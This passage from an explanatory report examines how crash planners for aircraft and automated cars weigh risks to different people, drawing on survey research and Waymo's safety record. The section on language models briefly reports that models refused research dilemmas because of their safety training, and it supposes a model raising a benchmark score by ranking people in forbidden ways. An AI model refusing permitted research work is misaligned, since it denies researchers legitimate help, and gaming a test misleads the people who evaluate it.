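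The rest of the cost is a weighted sum that guides the search. Population has a weight of 0.5, traffic ahead of the aircraft has 0.25, and three terms that keep the glide on course share the remaining 0.25. Although population has the largest weight, its term can never add more than 0.5, while time in traffic can add up to 1 per second. Half a second in the busiest airspace therefore adds as much to the cost as flying over the most crowded neighbourhood on the map. Tekaslan and Atkins acknowledge that traffic tends to dominate, and that population affects the search only where traffic risk is negligible.

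The planner also ignores the population below while the aircraft is above 5,000 feet. Tekaslan and Atkins (2025) explain in *Gradient-Guided Search for Autonomous Contingency Landing Planning* that a high aircraft will fly well past the people now beneath it before it reaches the ground, even in a steep descent. At an assumed glide of nine feet forward for every foot down, an aircraft at 5,000 feet would travel about eight and a half miles.

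That is a good reason when only the engine has failed, but not when the aircraft breaks up or spins, because it may then fall on people almost directly below. The cut-off is also measured from sea level. This makes little difference in Washington, but Denver is more than 5,000 feet up, so the same setting there would exclude everybody. A designer should measure height above the ground.

Below the cut-off, people count for more as the aircraft descends, but for less as it approaches the runway. Tekaslan and Atkins make the second adjustment because the aircraft has to land at the airport, whoever lives beside it. For an emergency that starts below 5,000 feet, the two adjustments multiply to roughly x(1 − x)², where x is the fraction of the glide completed. The product peaks at about 0.148 a third of the way along. At nine tenths it is 0.009, so a person living under that point counts for about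 6 per cent as much as one living under the one-third point.

The planner chooses an airport without taking into account the people who live near it. This makes the search simpler, but it is hard to justify morally. If a gliding aircraft falls short of the runway, it will probably hit somebody near the airport. It may be impossible to avoid those residents on the way to that runway, but that is a reason to consider them when choosing the airport.

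### How well the planner performed

Tekaslan and Atkins compared their search planner with a simpler one that uses Dubins paths, which join straight lines and turns of fixed radius. Both planners found a path in 963 of 1,000 simulated emergencies. The search planner had lower total risk in 697 of those cases, or 72 per cent. Its total risk averaged 11.9, against 16.8 for the Dubins planner, and its highest was 52.4, against 91.7.

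The search planner did much better at avoiding aircraft than at avoiding people. Its traffic risk was lower than the geometric planner's in 645 cases and higher in 78. For ground risk, the figures were 559 and 367. The remaining cases were close to a tie. Tekaslan and Atkins attribute the weaker result to the way the search scores population. It keeps a running total for traffic but counts population only over the latest segment, so people the aircraft has already flown over drop out of the calculation. Adding a running total for population would help but would slow the search.

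The search is already slow for an emergency. With population included, it took about 9 seconds on average to find a path to the first-choice airport, compared with 2.9 seconds for traffic alone. The geometric planner takes well under a second. Tekaslan and Atkins set a limit of three seconds, roughly the time needed to steady the aircraft after the engine stops. Among flights to the first-choice airport where the two planners' risks clearly differed, the search had only a 36 per cent chance of finding a path with lower total risk within that limit. An aircraft at high altitude can wait longer, and an airline or drone operator could calculate paths before take-off, but the 72 per cent figure overstates how often the planner would help a pilot who needs an answer at once.

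### The weights as moral choices

Tekaslan and Atkins calculate total risk with a weight of 0.9075 for traffic and 0.0925 for population. One second in the busiest airspace therefore adds almost ten times as much to the total as one second over the most crowded neighbourhood.

The weights in this ratio are set so that traffic and population contribute equally on average, and they do not estimate how many people each kind of exposure would kill. Most of the sky is empty, so the average traffic score is only 0.014, compared with 0.1374 for population, and traffic gets the larger weight. If average traffic halved while the busiest spot stayed as busy, each second of traffic exposure would count about twice as much relative to population exposure, even though there would be fewer aircraft to hit.

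The most extreme case for ground risk began at 9,429 feet, three nautical miles from Joint Base Andrews. The search planner avoided almost all traffic by flying over densely populated areas, while the geometric planner detoured south over fewer people.

| | Search path | Geometric path |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic exposure | 0.32 s | 5.6 s |
| Population exposure | 148 s | 27.6 s |
| Total risk | 14.0 | 7.6 |

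The paper's text swaps the two traffic figures, but a caption gives them correctly. Exposure is measured in weighted seconds, so 148 seconds of population exposure could mean 148 seconds over the most crowded spot or 296 seconds over places half as dense. The search path added about 23 seconds of population exposure for each second of traffic exposure it avoided. The designers' total-risk formula counts one second of traffic exposure as equal to ten seconds of population exposure, so by their own measure the search path increased total risk.

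A pilot might never have to fly that path. In fully automatic mode, the system runs both planners and picks the path with the lower risk, which here is the geometric one if measured by total risk. In semi-automatic mode, it presents both paths, and the pilot or a ground operator decides. The case still shows that a search can produce a path far from the trade-off its designers would endorse, because the search uses different weights from the final comparison.

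Traffic exposure also covers both the danger of a collision and the disruption of other flights. A collision with an airliner could kill far more people than a Cessna falling on a house, which would justify a high weight. Disruption mostly means that other aircraft wait or take a longer route, and sparing airline passengers a ten-minute delay is not a good reason to fly a crippled aircraft over a crowded suburb. A designer who uses one number for both can't give collisions a high weight without also giving one to delays.

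Other aircraft can often get out of the way, too, unlike residents. Tekaslan and Atkins assumed in 2025 that other drones would avoid the one in distress, and in a later paper they expect an airport to halt its traffic for a crippled aircraft on its final approach. This is a reason to give traffic less weight when controllers have time to act, but they sometimes don't have it. Tekaslan and Atkins cite US Airways Flight 1549, which lost engine power so low over New York that coordinating by radio was too slow.

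Population exposure is also a rough measure, because it adds up time spent over people but leaves out the chance of a crash at each point, the area the aircraft would strike, and whether people are sheltered. If the aircraft reaches the runway, nobody beneath its path is hurt. A planner that compared expected deaths in the air, on the ground and on board would need better data, but it would at least weigh all three in the same units.

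### The pilot's case in numbers

Foot's pilot may have to choose between a runway and a field, but neither this planner nor emergency autoland makes that comparison. In an example with invented figures, an aircraft with four people on board has lost its engine near a town. Trying for the runway carries a 5 per cent chance of a crash that kills all four people on board and six residents. Landing in a rough field outside the town carries a 20 per cent chance that all four die, but puts nobody on the ground at risk.

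| Expected deaths | Runway | Field |
|---|---|---|
| On board | 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 |
| Residents | 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 | 0 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The runway minimises expected casualties. A constraint capping expected deaths among residents at 0.1 rules out the runway and leaves the field. A designer could also use a weighted sum, as road planners do, and count each resident's life as w times the life of someone on board. The runway then scores 0.2 + 0.3w and the field 0.8, so the field has the lower score when w is above 2.

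The reason to land in the field is that the residents are uninvolved, and Kauppinen's argument about cars would support putting more of the risk on those who travel. But the choice here depends on whether a resident should count for one and a half times or three times as much as someone aboard, which his argument doesn't determine.

Under casualty minimisation, the choice of landing place depends on how many people are on board. With two on board, the runway and the field tie at 0.4 expected deaths. A pilot flying alone should take the field, which has 0.2 expected deaths against 0.35 for the runway. So the software would need to know how many seats are occupied.

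The cap rules out the runway however many people are on board, which becomes hard to defend for a large aircraft. With 100 people on board and the same probabilities, landing in the field would cause 20 expected deaths and landing on the runway 5.3. Choosing the field would therefore add almost 15 expected deaths overall to avoid 0.3 among residents. A designer could relax the cap when the difference is that large, but would then be weighing residents against passengers after all. A weighted sum would favour the field only if each resident counted for more than 50 times as much as a passenger.

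A designer also has to decide whether to limit the total risk to residents or the risk to each one. Suppose the crash could happen anywhere along the approach and kill any six of 6,000 residents. Each resident then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying (0.05 × 6 ÷ 6,000). A limit of 1 in 10,000 per resident would allow the runway, but the cap of 0.1 on total expected deaths forbids it.

Comparing people one at a time also favours the runway. Landing in the field adds 15 percentage points to the risk for each person on board, which is 3,000 times the risk to any resident under the runway approach. The best reply is that spreading the danger over more houses doesn't save anybody, because a crash would kill six residents whether 6,000 people shared the risk or only six did.

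Small errors in the probabilities can also reverse the choice. Casualty minimisation favours the field if the chance of a crash on the way to the runway is above 8 per cent instead of 5, and a pilot with a dead engine can hardly tell those apart. The cap requires the field whenever that chance is above about 1.7 per cent. With these figures, the cap gives the same answer across a much wider range of estimates, but it puts the people on board in greater danger.

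## Setting the weights: what the public and experts prefer

Someone has to decide whether a resident under a flight path counts for one and a half times or three times as much as a passenger. The designers of road planners face the same kind of decision about occupants, pedestrians and cyclists. Engineers can calculate how a weight changes a planner's behaviour, but not which weight is right. Geisslinger took the weights in his thesis from an online survey, and other researchers have put crash dilemmas to the public, to the people who build automated vehicles and to language models. All of these studies are about cars, so they provide little evidence of how people would weigh an aircraft's passengers against the residents below.

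### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans, each with 182 to 451 participants. In the first, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval averaged only 23 per cent when the sacrifice would save a single pedestrian, and rose with the number saved.

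The third survey asked people to imagine riding with someone else, such as a family member. They still rated the sacrifice as more moral than not, but their median likelihood of buying a car that minimised casualties was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers at all costs. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points between different algorithms. They gave the algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a choice for other people's cars, but only 33 as a choice for their own.

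The sixth survey suggests that a law requiring every car to minimise casualties would put buyers off. The median likelihood of buying was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that regulation might delay a safer technology and so cause more deaths than it prevented. Suppose, with invented figures, that automated cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and that a casualty-minimising setting would prevent another ten. If the law delayed the cars by one year, the setting would take 100 years to prevent as many deaths as the delay had caused.

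That argument depends on the purchase figures, which are doubtful. The surveys date from 2015, when hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the gap might not last. Respondents also read a description of their own death just before answering the questions about buying. If unavoidable crashes are as rare as the example assumes, a well-informed buyer has little reason to base the purchase on the setting.

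### The Moral Machine

The largest study is an online game. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players saw two pictures of an unavoidable crash, one for each path the car could take, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. The game varied nine factors:

- humans or pets
- more people or fewer
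- young or old
- pedestrians or passengers
- people crossing legally or illegally
- women or men
- fit or unfit people
- high or low social status
- staying on course or swerving

Players most strongly preferred to spare humans, larger groups and the young. Young characters had a 49-point advantage over old ones, meaning that players spared the young about three times in four. Players had weaker preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people.

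Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The preference for saving the young was weaker in an Eastern cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a Southern cluster made up largely of Latin American countries. People in individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the larger group. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. A planner that gives less weight to the safety of rule-breakers might therefore seem fair in some countries but harsh in others.

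Anyone who found the website could play, so the sample is huge but not representative. Awad and colleagues reply that the differences between countries match known cultural and economic differences. This suggests that the answers are meaningful, but not that the players resemble people in their countries who didn't play. Players also had to choose one of two outcomes. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) notes that many people choose a neutral option when similar dilemmas offer one, so the game may overstate some preferences.

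A designer can't use the results as weights either, because they measure how often people choose something, not how much they would give up for it. Suppose everyone thought a child's life counted for 1 per cent more than an adult's. If they had to choose between one child and one adult, they would all spare the child, and the preference would look overwhelming. But a weight of 1.01 would rarely change which path a planner takes.

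### Choosing at the wheel

People might act differently if they were driving. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, put 189 people in a virtual car that had to hit whoever was standing in one of two lanes. When one lane held one person and the other held two or six, only seven participants hit the larger group. Twelve did when the larger group had four people.

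Faulhaber and colleagues placed one adult on the pavement and between two and six in the road. They expected participants to protect the person on the pavement, who had not stepped into traffic. In every version, more participants drove onto the pavement than into the group, most clearly when the group had at least three people. Surprisingly few of these drivers followed the constraint that Hübner and White defend, which keeps uninvolved people out of a crash.

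In another test, participants could drive off a cliff instead of hitting between two and seven people. About half consistently chose the cliff. Across all participants, the simple rule that best fitted the results was to choose the cliff when there were at least five people in the other lane. The cliff was virtual, so choosing it put no participant in real danger. Some participants also said afterwards that the car had been going too slowly to kill a pedestrian, which could have given them a reason to hit the group even if they didn't value their own lives more.

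### Sharing out a risk instead of a death

Real planners mostly deal with small probabilities. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) ran four experiments that varied the risk of injury and asked people to program a car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most people chose the pedestrians, but the risk each side faced affected the choice.

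Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, used a scenario in which a crash was not certain. They showed 1,807 people in Germany an automated car driving between two other vehicles and asked each person to slide it to where it should drive. The sample was representative by age, sex and region. The closer the car came to a vehicle, the more likely it was to hit that vehicle, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position had the lowest chance of a collision.

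On average, participants moved the automated car away from whichever vehicle had more people in it. With five people on one side and one on the other, the fitted average on the 99-step slider was about 61 steps from the fuller car when the automated car was empty, and about 58 when participants imagined themselves inside. The difference between the conditions was not statistically significant.

An example with invented figures shows what the participants were accepting. You are alone in the automated car, with five people in the car on your left and one in the car on your right. If your car stays in the middle, it has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting each. Moving right cuts the chance of hitting the fuller car to 0.5 in a million but raises the chance of hitting the other car to 1.8 in a million.

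| Per million journeys | Middle | Further right |
|---|---|---|
| Your own expected deaths | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3 |
| Everyone's expected deaths | 6 + 2 = 8 | 3 + 3.6 = 6.6 |

Moving right saves lives overall but makes you slightly less safe. Participants probably understood this, since 92 per cent of the 108 people in a follow-up knew that the middle was safest for the automated car.

Krügel and Uhl infer that people are more altruistic about risks than about certain death, which would weaken the dilemma that Bonnefon and colleagues found. This is plausible, since people will accept a small danger for the sake of others more readily than certain death. But Krügel and Uhl asked where the car should drive, and participants in the earlier surveys also gave unselfish answers about what a car should do. They became selfish when asked about buying one. The dilemma may be just as strong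 for risks, and finding out will require asking people which lane-positioning software they would pay for. Krügel and Uhl themselves suggest repeating the experiment with participants who lose money when their car crashes.

The experiment also didn't give participants exact probabilities, so it shows which way they wanted to move the car but not how much weight they gave each life. Participants gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but that difference could be due to chance.

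### What the people who build these vehicles think

Engineers have more influence over the weights than survey participants do. *All things equal* (Milford, Malgir and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 46 experts, of whom 33 had worked directly on automated vehicles and three were regulators. The experts considered two cases. In the first, a car must hit one of two pedestrians. In the second, a boulder falls in front of the car, which must either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers then changed the details to see what would change an expert's mind.

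| Reason for changing or keeping an opinion | Experts |
|---|---|
| The number of lives | 17 |
| Traffic rules | 10 |
| Who took the risk or was responsible | 10 |
| Whether the victims were good people | 5 |
| Protecting the occupant | 3 |

Experts most often cited the number of people at risk, but they often attached conditions. One would save the larger group only if everything else were equal, and another set a high bar for killing one person to save the people on a bus. Some would steer away from a group because a car can predict one person's movements more easily than a crowd's. In the boulder case, eight experts refused to send the car onto the pavement, however many occupants it had, because the occupants had chosen to travel and the pedestrian had not. This is close to Kauppinen's view.

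Even some experts had preferences that the law forbids a car to act on. Five wanted to consider the victims' character, and one of them asked how valuable each person was to society. Six gave evasive answers or none. The experts were asked different follow-up questions, so the counts can't show which principle they would put first. Nearly all of them also worked in Western countries.

A second paper by Milford, Elger and Shaw, *'That's just weird'* (2025), reports that experts held humans ultimately responsible for what a car does in a collision. Some were uneasy that software lacks gut feeling and would decide every case in the same way. Others preferred to leave the decision to the machine.

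### Does discussion change the answer?

In surveys where people click on a picture, each answer takes a few seconds and requires no reason. The British Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research*, published in June 2026, describes a slower method. The research used six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, and half of the workshops were for people who didn't drive. Participants questioned an expert, sorted scenarios and debated what "careful and competent" driving means.

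They described it in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, being predictable and following the rules, and rarely mentioned casualty figures unprompted. They wanted the government to set the standard and distrusted manufacturers' claims about their own cars. When asked afterwards what evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification and 16 chose real-world safety results. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* explains that the government's draft safety principles are also based on behaviours.

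The research describes no exercise in which participants had to choose whom a car should hit, although the Leicester drivers said that an automated vehicle would have to "manage moral decisions". It therefore can't show that people reject casualty minimisation after discussing it. Someone who wants a car to be predictable in everyday driving may also want it to spare the larger group in a crash.

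For a Finnish master's thesis, *Ethical autonomous vehicles*, Saarinen (2024) interviewed five people about the dilemmas and then held a group discussion aimed at consensus. The group favoured a predictable car that keeps harm with whoever is responsible for the danger, by default the car's user. Ranking people by age met fierce opposition. Saarinen suggests that people may rank others in surveys only because they don't have to defend their choices.

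Five people in one country are very weak evidence for this idea, and other studies suggest the opposite, although it would explain why players of the Moral Machine spared executives over homeless people. The experts in Milford's interviews had to defend their answers, and their most common reason was still the number of lives at stake. Five of them defended ranking people by character.

Giving people time to think doesn't clearly favour bystanders either. In the first of seven studies in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019), a car had to kill either its passenger or a pedestrian. People chose to kill the pedestrian 21.5 per cent of the time when they had five seconds to answer, and 36.5 per cent of the time when they had thirty. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which time pressure made people less inclined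 to save the greater number. However, thirty seconds of thought is not the same as a discussion, and the pedestrian was crossing the road rather than standing on the pavement.

To settle the question, researchers would have to give a large sample the same dilemmas and randomly assign each person either to click an answer or to deliberate. Even then, they would have to take care that their explanations did not sway participants. In the British workshops, support for the "careful and competent" standard rose from 38 to 73 per cent, partly because the organisers showed participants a graph that placed the standard above average driving.

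### Language models on the same dilemmas

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) put these dilemmas to language models and found that larger models more closely match the human preferences recorded by the Moral Machine. The improvement follows a power law, so each doubling in model size closes a similar fraction of the remaining gap.

The answers also depend on how researchers obtain them. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models often refused to answer such dilemmas at first because of their safety training. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) asked models from several companies to make a decision and then justify it. It also compared reasoning and ordinary versions of the same models, and found that prompts to reason affected how decisive and coherent the answers were.

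Matching human preferences more closely isn't necessarily an improvement, because those preferences include sparing the young and people of high status. A model could raise its score by learning to rank people in ways that Germany and the EU forbid. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) go further and argue that no benchmark can measure whether an AI system is ethical. Philosophers use dilemmas to expose conflicts between theories, and the dilemmas have no established correct answers to score a system against. LaCroix and Luccioni think it is better to ask which values a system has and whose they are.

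These tests are very weak evidence of how driving software would behave. The language model is told that the brakes have failed and that five people will die, whereas a planner has to pick a path within a fraction of a second, using uncertain predictions of where people will be. Even if a carmaker used a language model to choose manoeuvres, the model's answer to a written question might not match the path it chose from camera images. A useful test would put that model in a driving simulator and record what the car does.

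### Should preferences set the weights at all?

One practical argument for using public preferences is that a perfect ethical solution would be useless if citizens disliked it and refused to use the cars, as Awad and colleagues point out. Krügel and Uhl add an argument about consent. People asked in advance can say how risks ought to be shared, before self-interest takes over in traffic, and programming the car accordingly commits them to their answer. They suggest that a car trained on the judgments of a representative sample could count as carrying out a collective agreement.

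A preference shows only what somebody wants, and it may be a prejudice. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) illustrates this by noting that the Moral Machine left out race. It argues that leaving out racial bias made the record incomplete if the aim was to record people's preferences, and that the researchers should have judged the other preferences too if they wanted to find out what cars should do. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), one of the game's creators said its purpose was purely descriptive, but others have since treated its data as a test of whether an algorithm acts morally.

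Preferences also shift with details that shouldn't matter, such as whose position people imagine themselves in. In Frank's first study, people who imagined being the passenger chose to kill the pedestrian 32.4 per cent of the time, compared with 22.8 per cent for those who imagined being the pedestrian. Weights based on a survey will therefore depend on which perspective it uses.

Moral intuitions also vary across cultures. *What should AI see?* (2022) warns that following each region's intuitions may lead to moral relativism, while following the majority's may lead to systematic discrimination against vulnerable minorities.

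Averaging everyone's preferences doesn't fully protect minorities. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines a method for learning each person's preferences from the Moral Machine and combining them. It shows that a minority gets its way in less than its proportional share of cases, even when everybody answers honestly. Suppose 80 per cent of people care only about total casualties and 20 per cent care only about protecting bystanders. A planner that uses the average weights, 0.8 for casualties and 0.2 for bystanders, sides with the minority only when the benefit to bystanders is more than four times the increase in casualties. If benefits and increases of every size up to the same maximum are equally likely, that happens in one in eight of the cases where the two groups disagree, which is less than the minority's proportional share of one in five.

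These objections are strongest against letting preferences decide who may be harmed. They are weaker once the law has ruled out ranking people and a designer has excluded manoeuvres such as driving onto an occupied pavement. Someone still has to decide how much delay a cyclist's safety is worth, and public judgments are a better basis for that than an engineer's guess. *How does the method change what we measure?* similarly holds that such studies can supply starting values for decision models but not a blueprint for cars. *Goodness behind a wheel* notes that some researchers would combine lay intuitions with expert judgment. This could help filter out prejudice, but only if the experts have to justify their own preferences too.

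### One standard or the owner's choice

Another option is to let owners choose the crash settings. According to Saarinen, Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues argued in 2017 that automated cars make roads safer whatever their settings, so regulators should allow settings that appeal to buyers and get the cars onto the road sooner. This would avoid the fall in sales that Bonnefon and colleagues feared.

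Gogoll and Müller base their case for a mandatory setting on a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives invented figures for one car user's yearly chance of dying, in millionths.

| Your car | Other cars minimise harm | Other cars protect their occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises harm | 5 | 9 |
| Protects its occupant | 4 | 8 |

Each buyer who chooses self-protection lowers their own risk by one in a million, but if everyone does so, each person's risk is 8 in a million instead of 5. Manufacturers have the same incentive to favour occupants because they compete for these buyers. Milford and colleagues report that Mercedes-Benz said in 2016 that it would put occupants first, and drew heavy public criticism.

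Milford and colleagues describe a 2023 survey of 460 people. Respondents were reluctant to sacrifice themselves for five others, but also reluctant to sacrifice five others for one pedestrian. They liked a mixed design that minimises casualties when only pedestrians are in danger and has a separate rule for the occupant.

A stronger objection to owner-chosen settings is that they give no say to people who don't own cars, even though the settings affect them too. A single public standard at least lets these people take part through elections and consultations. It also makes responsibility clearer. With owner-chosen settings, if an owner picks a setting that favours the car's occupants and the car kills a pedestrian, the manufacturer can blame the owner, who may never have understood what the setting did.

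A compromise would be to set a public minimum for the weight given to other people's safety, which owners could raise but not lower. The EU's rule on occupants already allows this. Someone travelling alone may reasonably accept more danger to spare a pedestrian. But the same setting would apply to a child in the back seat, who didn't choose it.

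## Checking what deployed vehicles do

A public minimum standard for other people's safety is of little use unless someone can check that cars meet it. An outsider can study a manufacturer's documents, test the software in simulated emergencies, reconstruct crashes, or analyse the records of a whole fleet.

### Reading the design and testing the car

Documents are the most direct evidence when a planner has written rules. A reviewer who has a cost function like Geisslinger's can read the weights and work out which path the planner would choose for any set of risks. The safety cases that regulators increasingly require could naturally include this information.

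But documents describe what the designers intended, and a car with faulty perception may do something else. A fix can also fail on the road. According to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), US regulators are investigating whether a software change stopped Waymo's robotaxis from illegally passing stopped school buses, because reports of it continued afterwards. (Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project.)

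A learned planner has no such weights to read, but a reviewer can still learn from documents what the training rewarded and whether separate software checks each path before the car follows it. The reviewer has to test the planner to find out how it weighs one person's risk against another's.

A tester can repeat the same emergency while changing a single detail. In an invented example, one path puts a risk of 0.02 on the car's occupant, and the other puts a risk on a pedestrian, which the tester lowers step by step. If the car switches to the pedestrian's path once her risk falls below 0.01, it is giving her safety twice the weight of the occupant's (0.02 ÷ 0.01). The tester can then replace her with a child to see whether the car weighs some people's safety more than others', or with five people to see whether it takes numbers into account.

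A planner that only adds up weighted risks should give the same ratio in every scene. A learned one might give 2 at a dry junction and 0.5 on a wet bend, so the tester needs many scenes and still can't rule out a different ratio in an untested one. The ratio also depends on the tester's own risk estimates, and the car's sensors may respond differently to a simulated pedestrian than to a real one.

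### Reconstructing a crash

Reconstructing a crash can establish who was in control and when the car reacted. In June 2026 a Tesla sped down a residential street in Katy, Texas, hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that federal investigators concluded he had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator to full speed.

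Without the car's data, outsiders may not even know whether a person was driving. That same month, a photograph of a Waymo that had hit a motorcyclist in London spread online as proof that driverless cars are dangerous. O'Malley (2026), who writes the newsletter *Odds and Ends of History*, asked Waymo about the crash, and it replied that one of its staff had been driving the car manually. That may well be true, but Waymo's statement was the only evidence the public had.

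A reconstruction covers one crash, so it can't directly show what the car would have done with two people in its path instead of one. Investigators can rerun the recorded scene with changes if the company gives them the software. The paths that the planner rejected, with their scores, would also help. A planner that scores paths with a formula can save these, but a learned planner that produces a single path may never have compared it with another.

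### Crash rates for whole fleets

In July 2026 Quartz (2026) and others reported that Waymo's cars had 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers, over more than 220 million miles. The figure comes from Waymo (2026), which published it on 24 June using data to the end of March. On 24 September Waymo raised it to 95 per cent, with data to the end of June. By then the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

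The company estimates that human drivers would have had 55 more of these crashes over the same distance, which implies about 3 for Waymo and 58 for humans. The March figures imply about 3 and 50. The estimated reduction rose from 94 to 95 per cent because Waymo drove roughly 50 million more miles without adding to its count. If the human rate is exactly right, three crashes are compatible with a true reduction of about 85 to 99 per cent. The count could rise, because Waymo uses police reports to decide which injuries were serious and marks a case as unknown until it has the report.

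These are the company's own calculations, but anyone can repeat them from public crash reports, and the methods come from peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that one of those papers, Kusano et al. (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, independently compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers in the same places. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was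 small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million miles. The study compared Waymo's cars with the overall driving population and with drivers of recent vehicles that have modern safety features. Bodily-injury claims were 90 per cent lower for Waymo's cars, even against the second group.

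| Measure | Driverless miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with serious injury or death (Waymo) | 271.3 million | 95% fewer |
| Crashes with any reported injury (Waymo) | 271.3 million | 82% fewer |
| Police-reportable crashes (Teoh and colleagues) | about 50 million | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with any injury (IIHS) | about 50 million | 81% fewer |
| Bodily-injury insurance claims (Swiss Re) | 25.3 million | 92% fewer |

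Waymo's cars almost certainly injure fewer people per mile than the average driver would on the same streets, though the comparison has several limits.

The figures for human drivers include those who were drunk, tired or distracted. Nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so the rates can't show whether a car is safer than the "careful and competent" driver of the British standard.

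Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too little for a comparison. In November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones, California called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and took them off freeways, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), and an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. Jang studied crashes from all US operators and found that empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the apparent gap in severity between driverless and human crashes. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell, by 82 per cent. That is a good reply, but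 it doesn't cover the figure for serious injuries.

Deaths are too rare to compare Waymo's death rate with the US rate. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) gives the US rate as 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. IIHS found that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so there is no rate for other companies.

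The written accounts in the federal reports should also be read with care, because the operators write them. Jang used a language model to classify which vehicle struck the other based on these accounts. The reports also record which parts of the vehicles touched, and by that measure the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, of which the model identified only 7. In at least 18 per cent of the crashes where an airbag deployed, the written account did not mention it.

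### Why a lower total doesn't show that harm is fairly shared

Total casualties can fall while one group becomes less safe, as happened to walkers in the imaginary town where cars swerved to spare people in the road. Waymo's record shows no sign of this. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number the company would expect human drivers to have over the same distance.

| Crashes with any reported injury | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo |
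|---|---|---|
| Involving pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| Involving cyclists | 65 | 9 |
| Involving motorcyclists | 43 | 8 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |

Every group benefits, and pedestrians benefit most. This is good evidence against a large transfer of risk onto people outside the car, but very little evidence of what the cars do when they can't avoid a crash. If the software favoured the car's occupant in emergencies and this caused one of the seven pedestrian crashes, removing the bias would raise the reduction in such crashes only from about 92 to 94 per cent.

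Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury anyone suffered, so a crash that injures five people counts the same as a crash that injures one. The federal reports don't give the number of injured people either, so nobody can use either source to check whether a car steers towards the smaller group.

The comparison also covers only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. If a robotaxi swerves and forces a cyclist into a parked van without touching her, the comparison leaves out her crash. Police data on human drivers have the same gap, so the comparison of rates is still fair, but it omits some of the clearest cases of a vehicle shifting risk from one person to another.

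### How often does a car have to choose between victims?

David Twohig, an industry expert who used to work for Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth. According to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), he argues that a driverless car could not, in theory, get into a situation where it was unable to prevent a crash. The French car site adds a sceptical "Vraiment ?" (really?).

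Waymo's own research contradicts the strong version of this claim, because it found that good driving can't always make up for another driver's mistake. The company reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, but only 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

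Real crashes show the same thing. In Miami Beach in July 2026, a car made a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle slid into the front of a stopped Waymo (The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*). A month later in Dallas, a man died after a car hit him and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026)). Neither account suggests that the robotaxi could choose between victims, so these cases refute the claim about preventing crashes but not the one about choosing.

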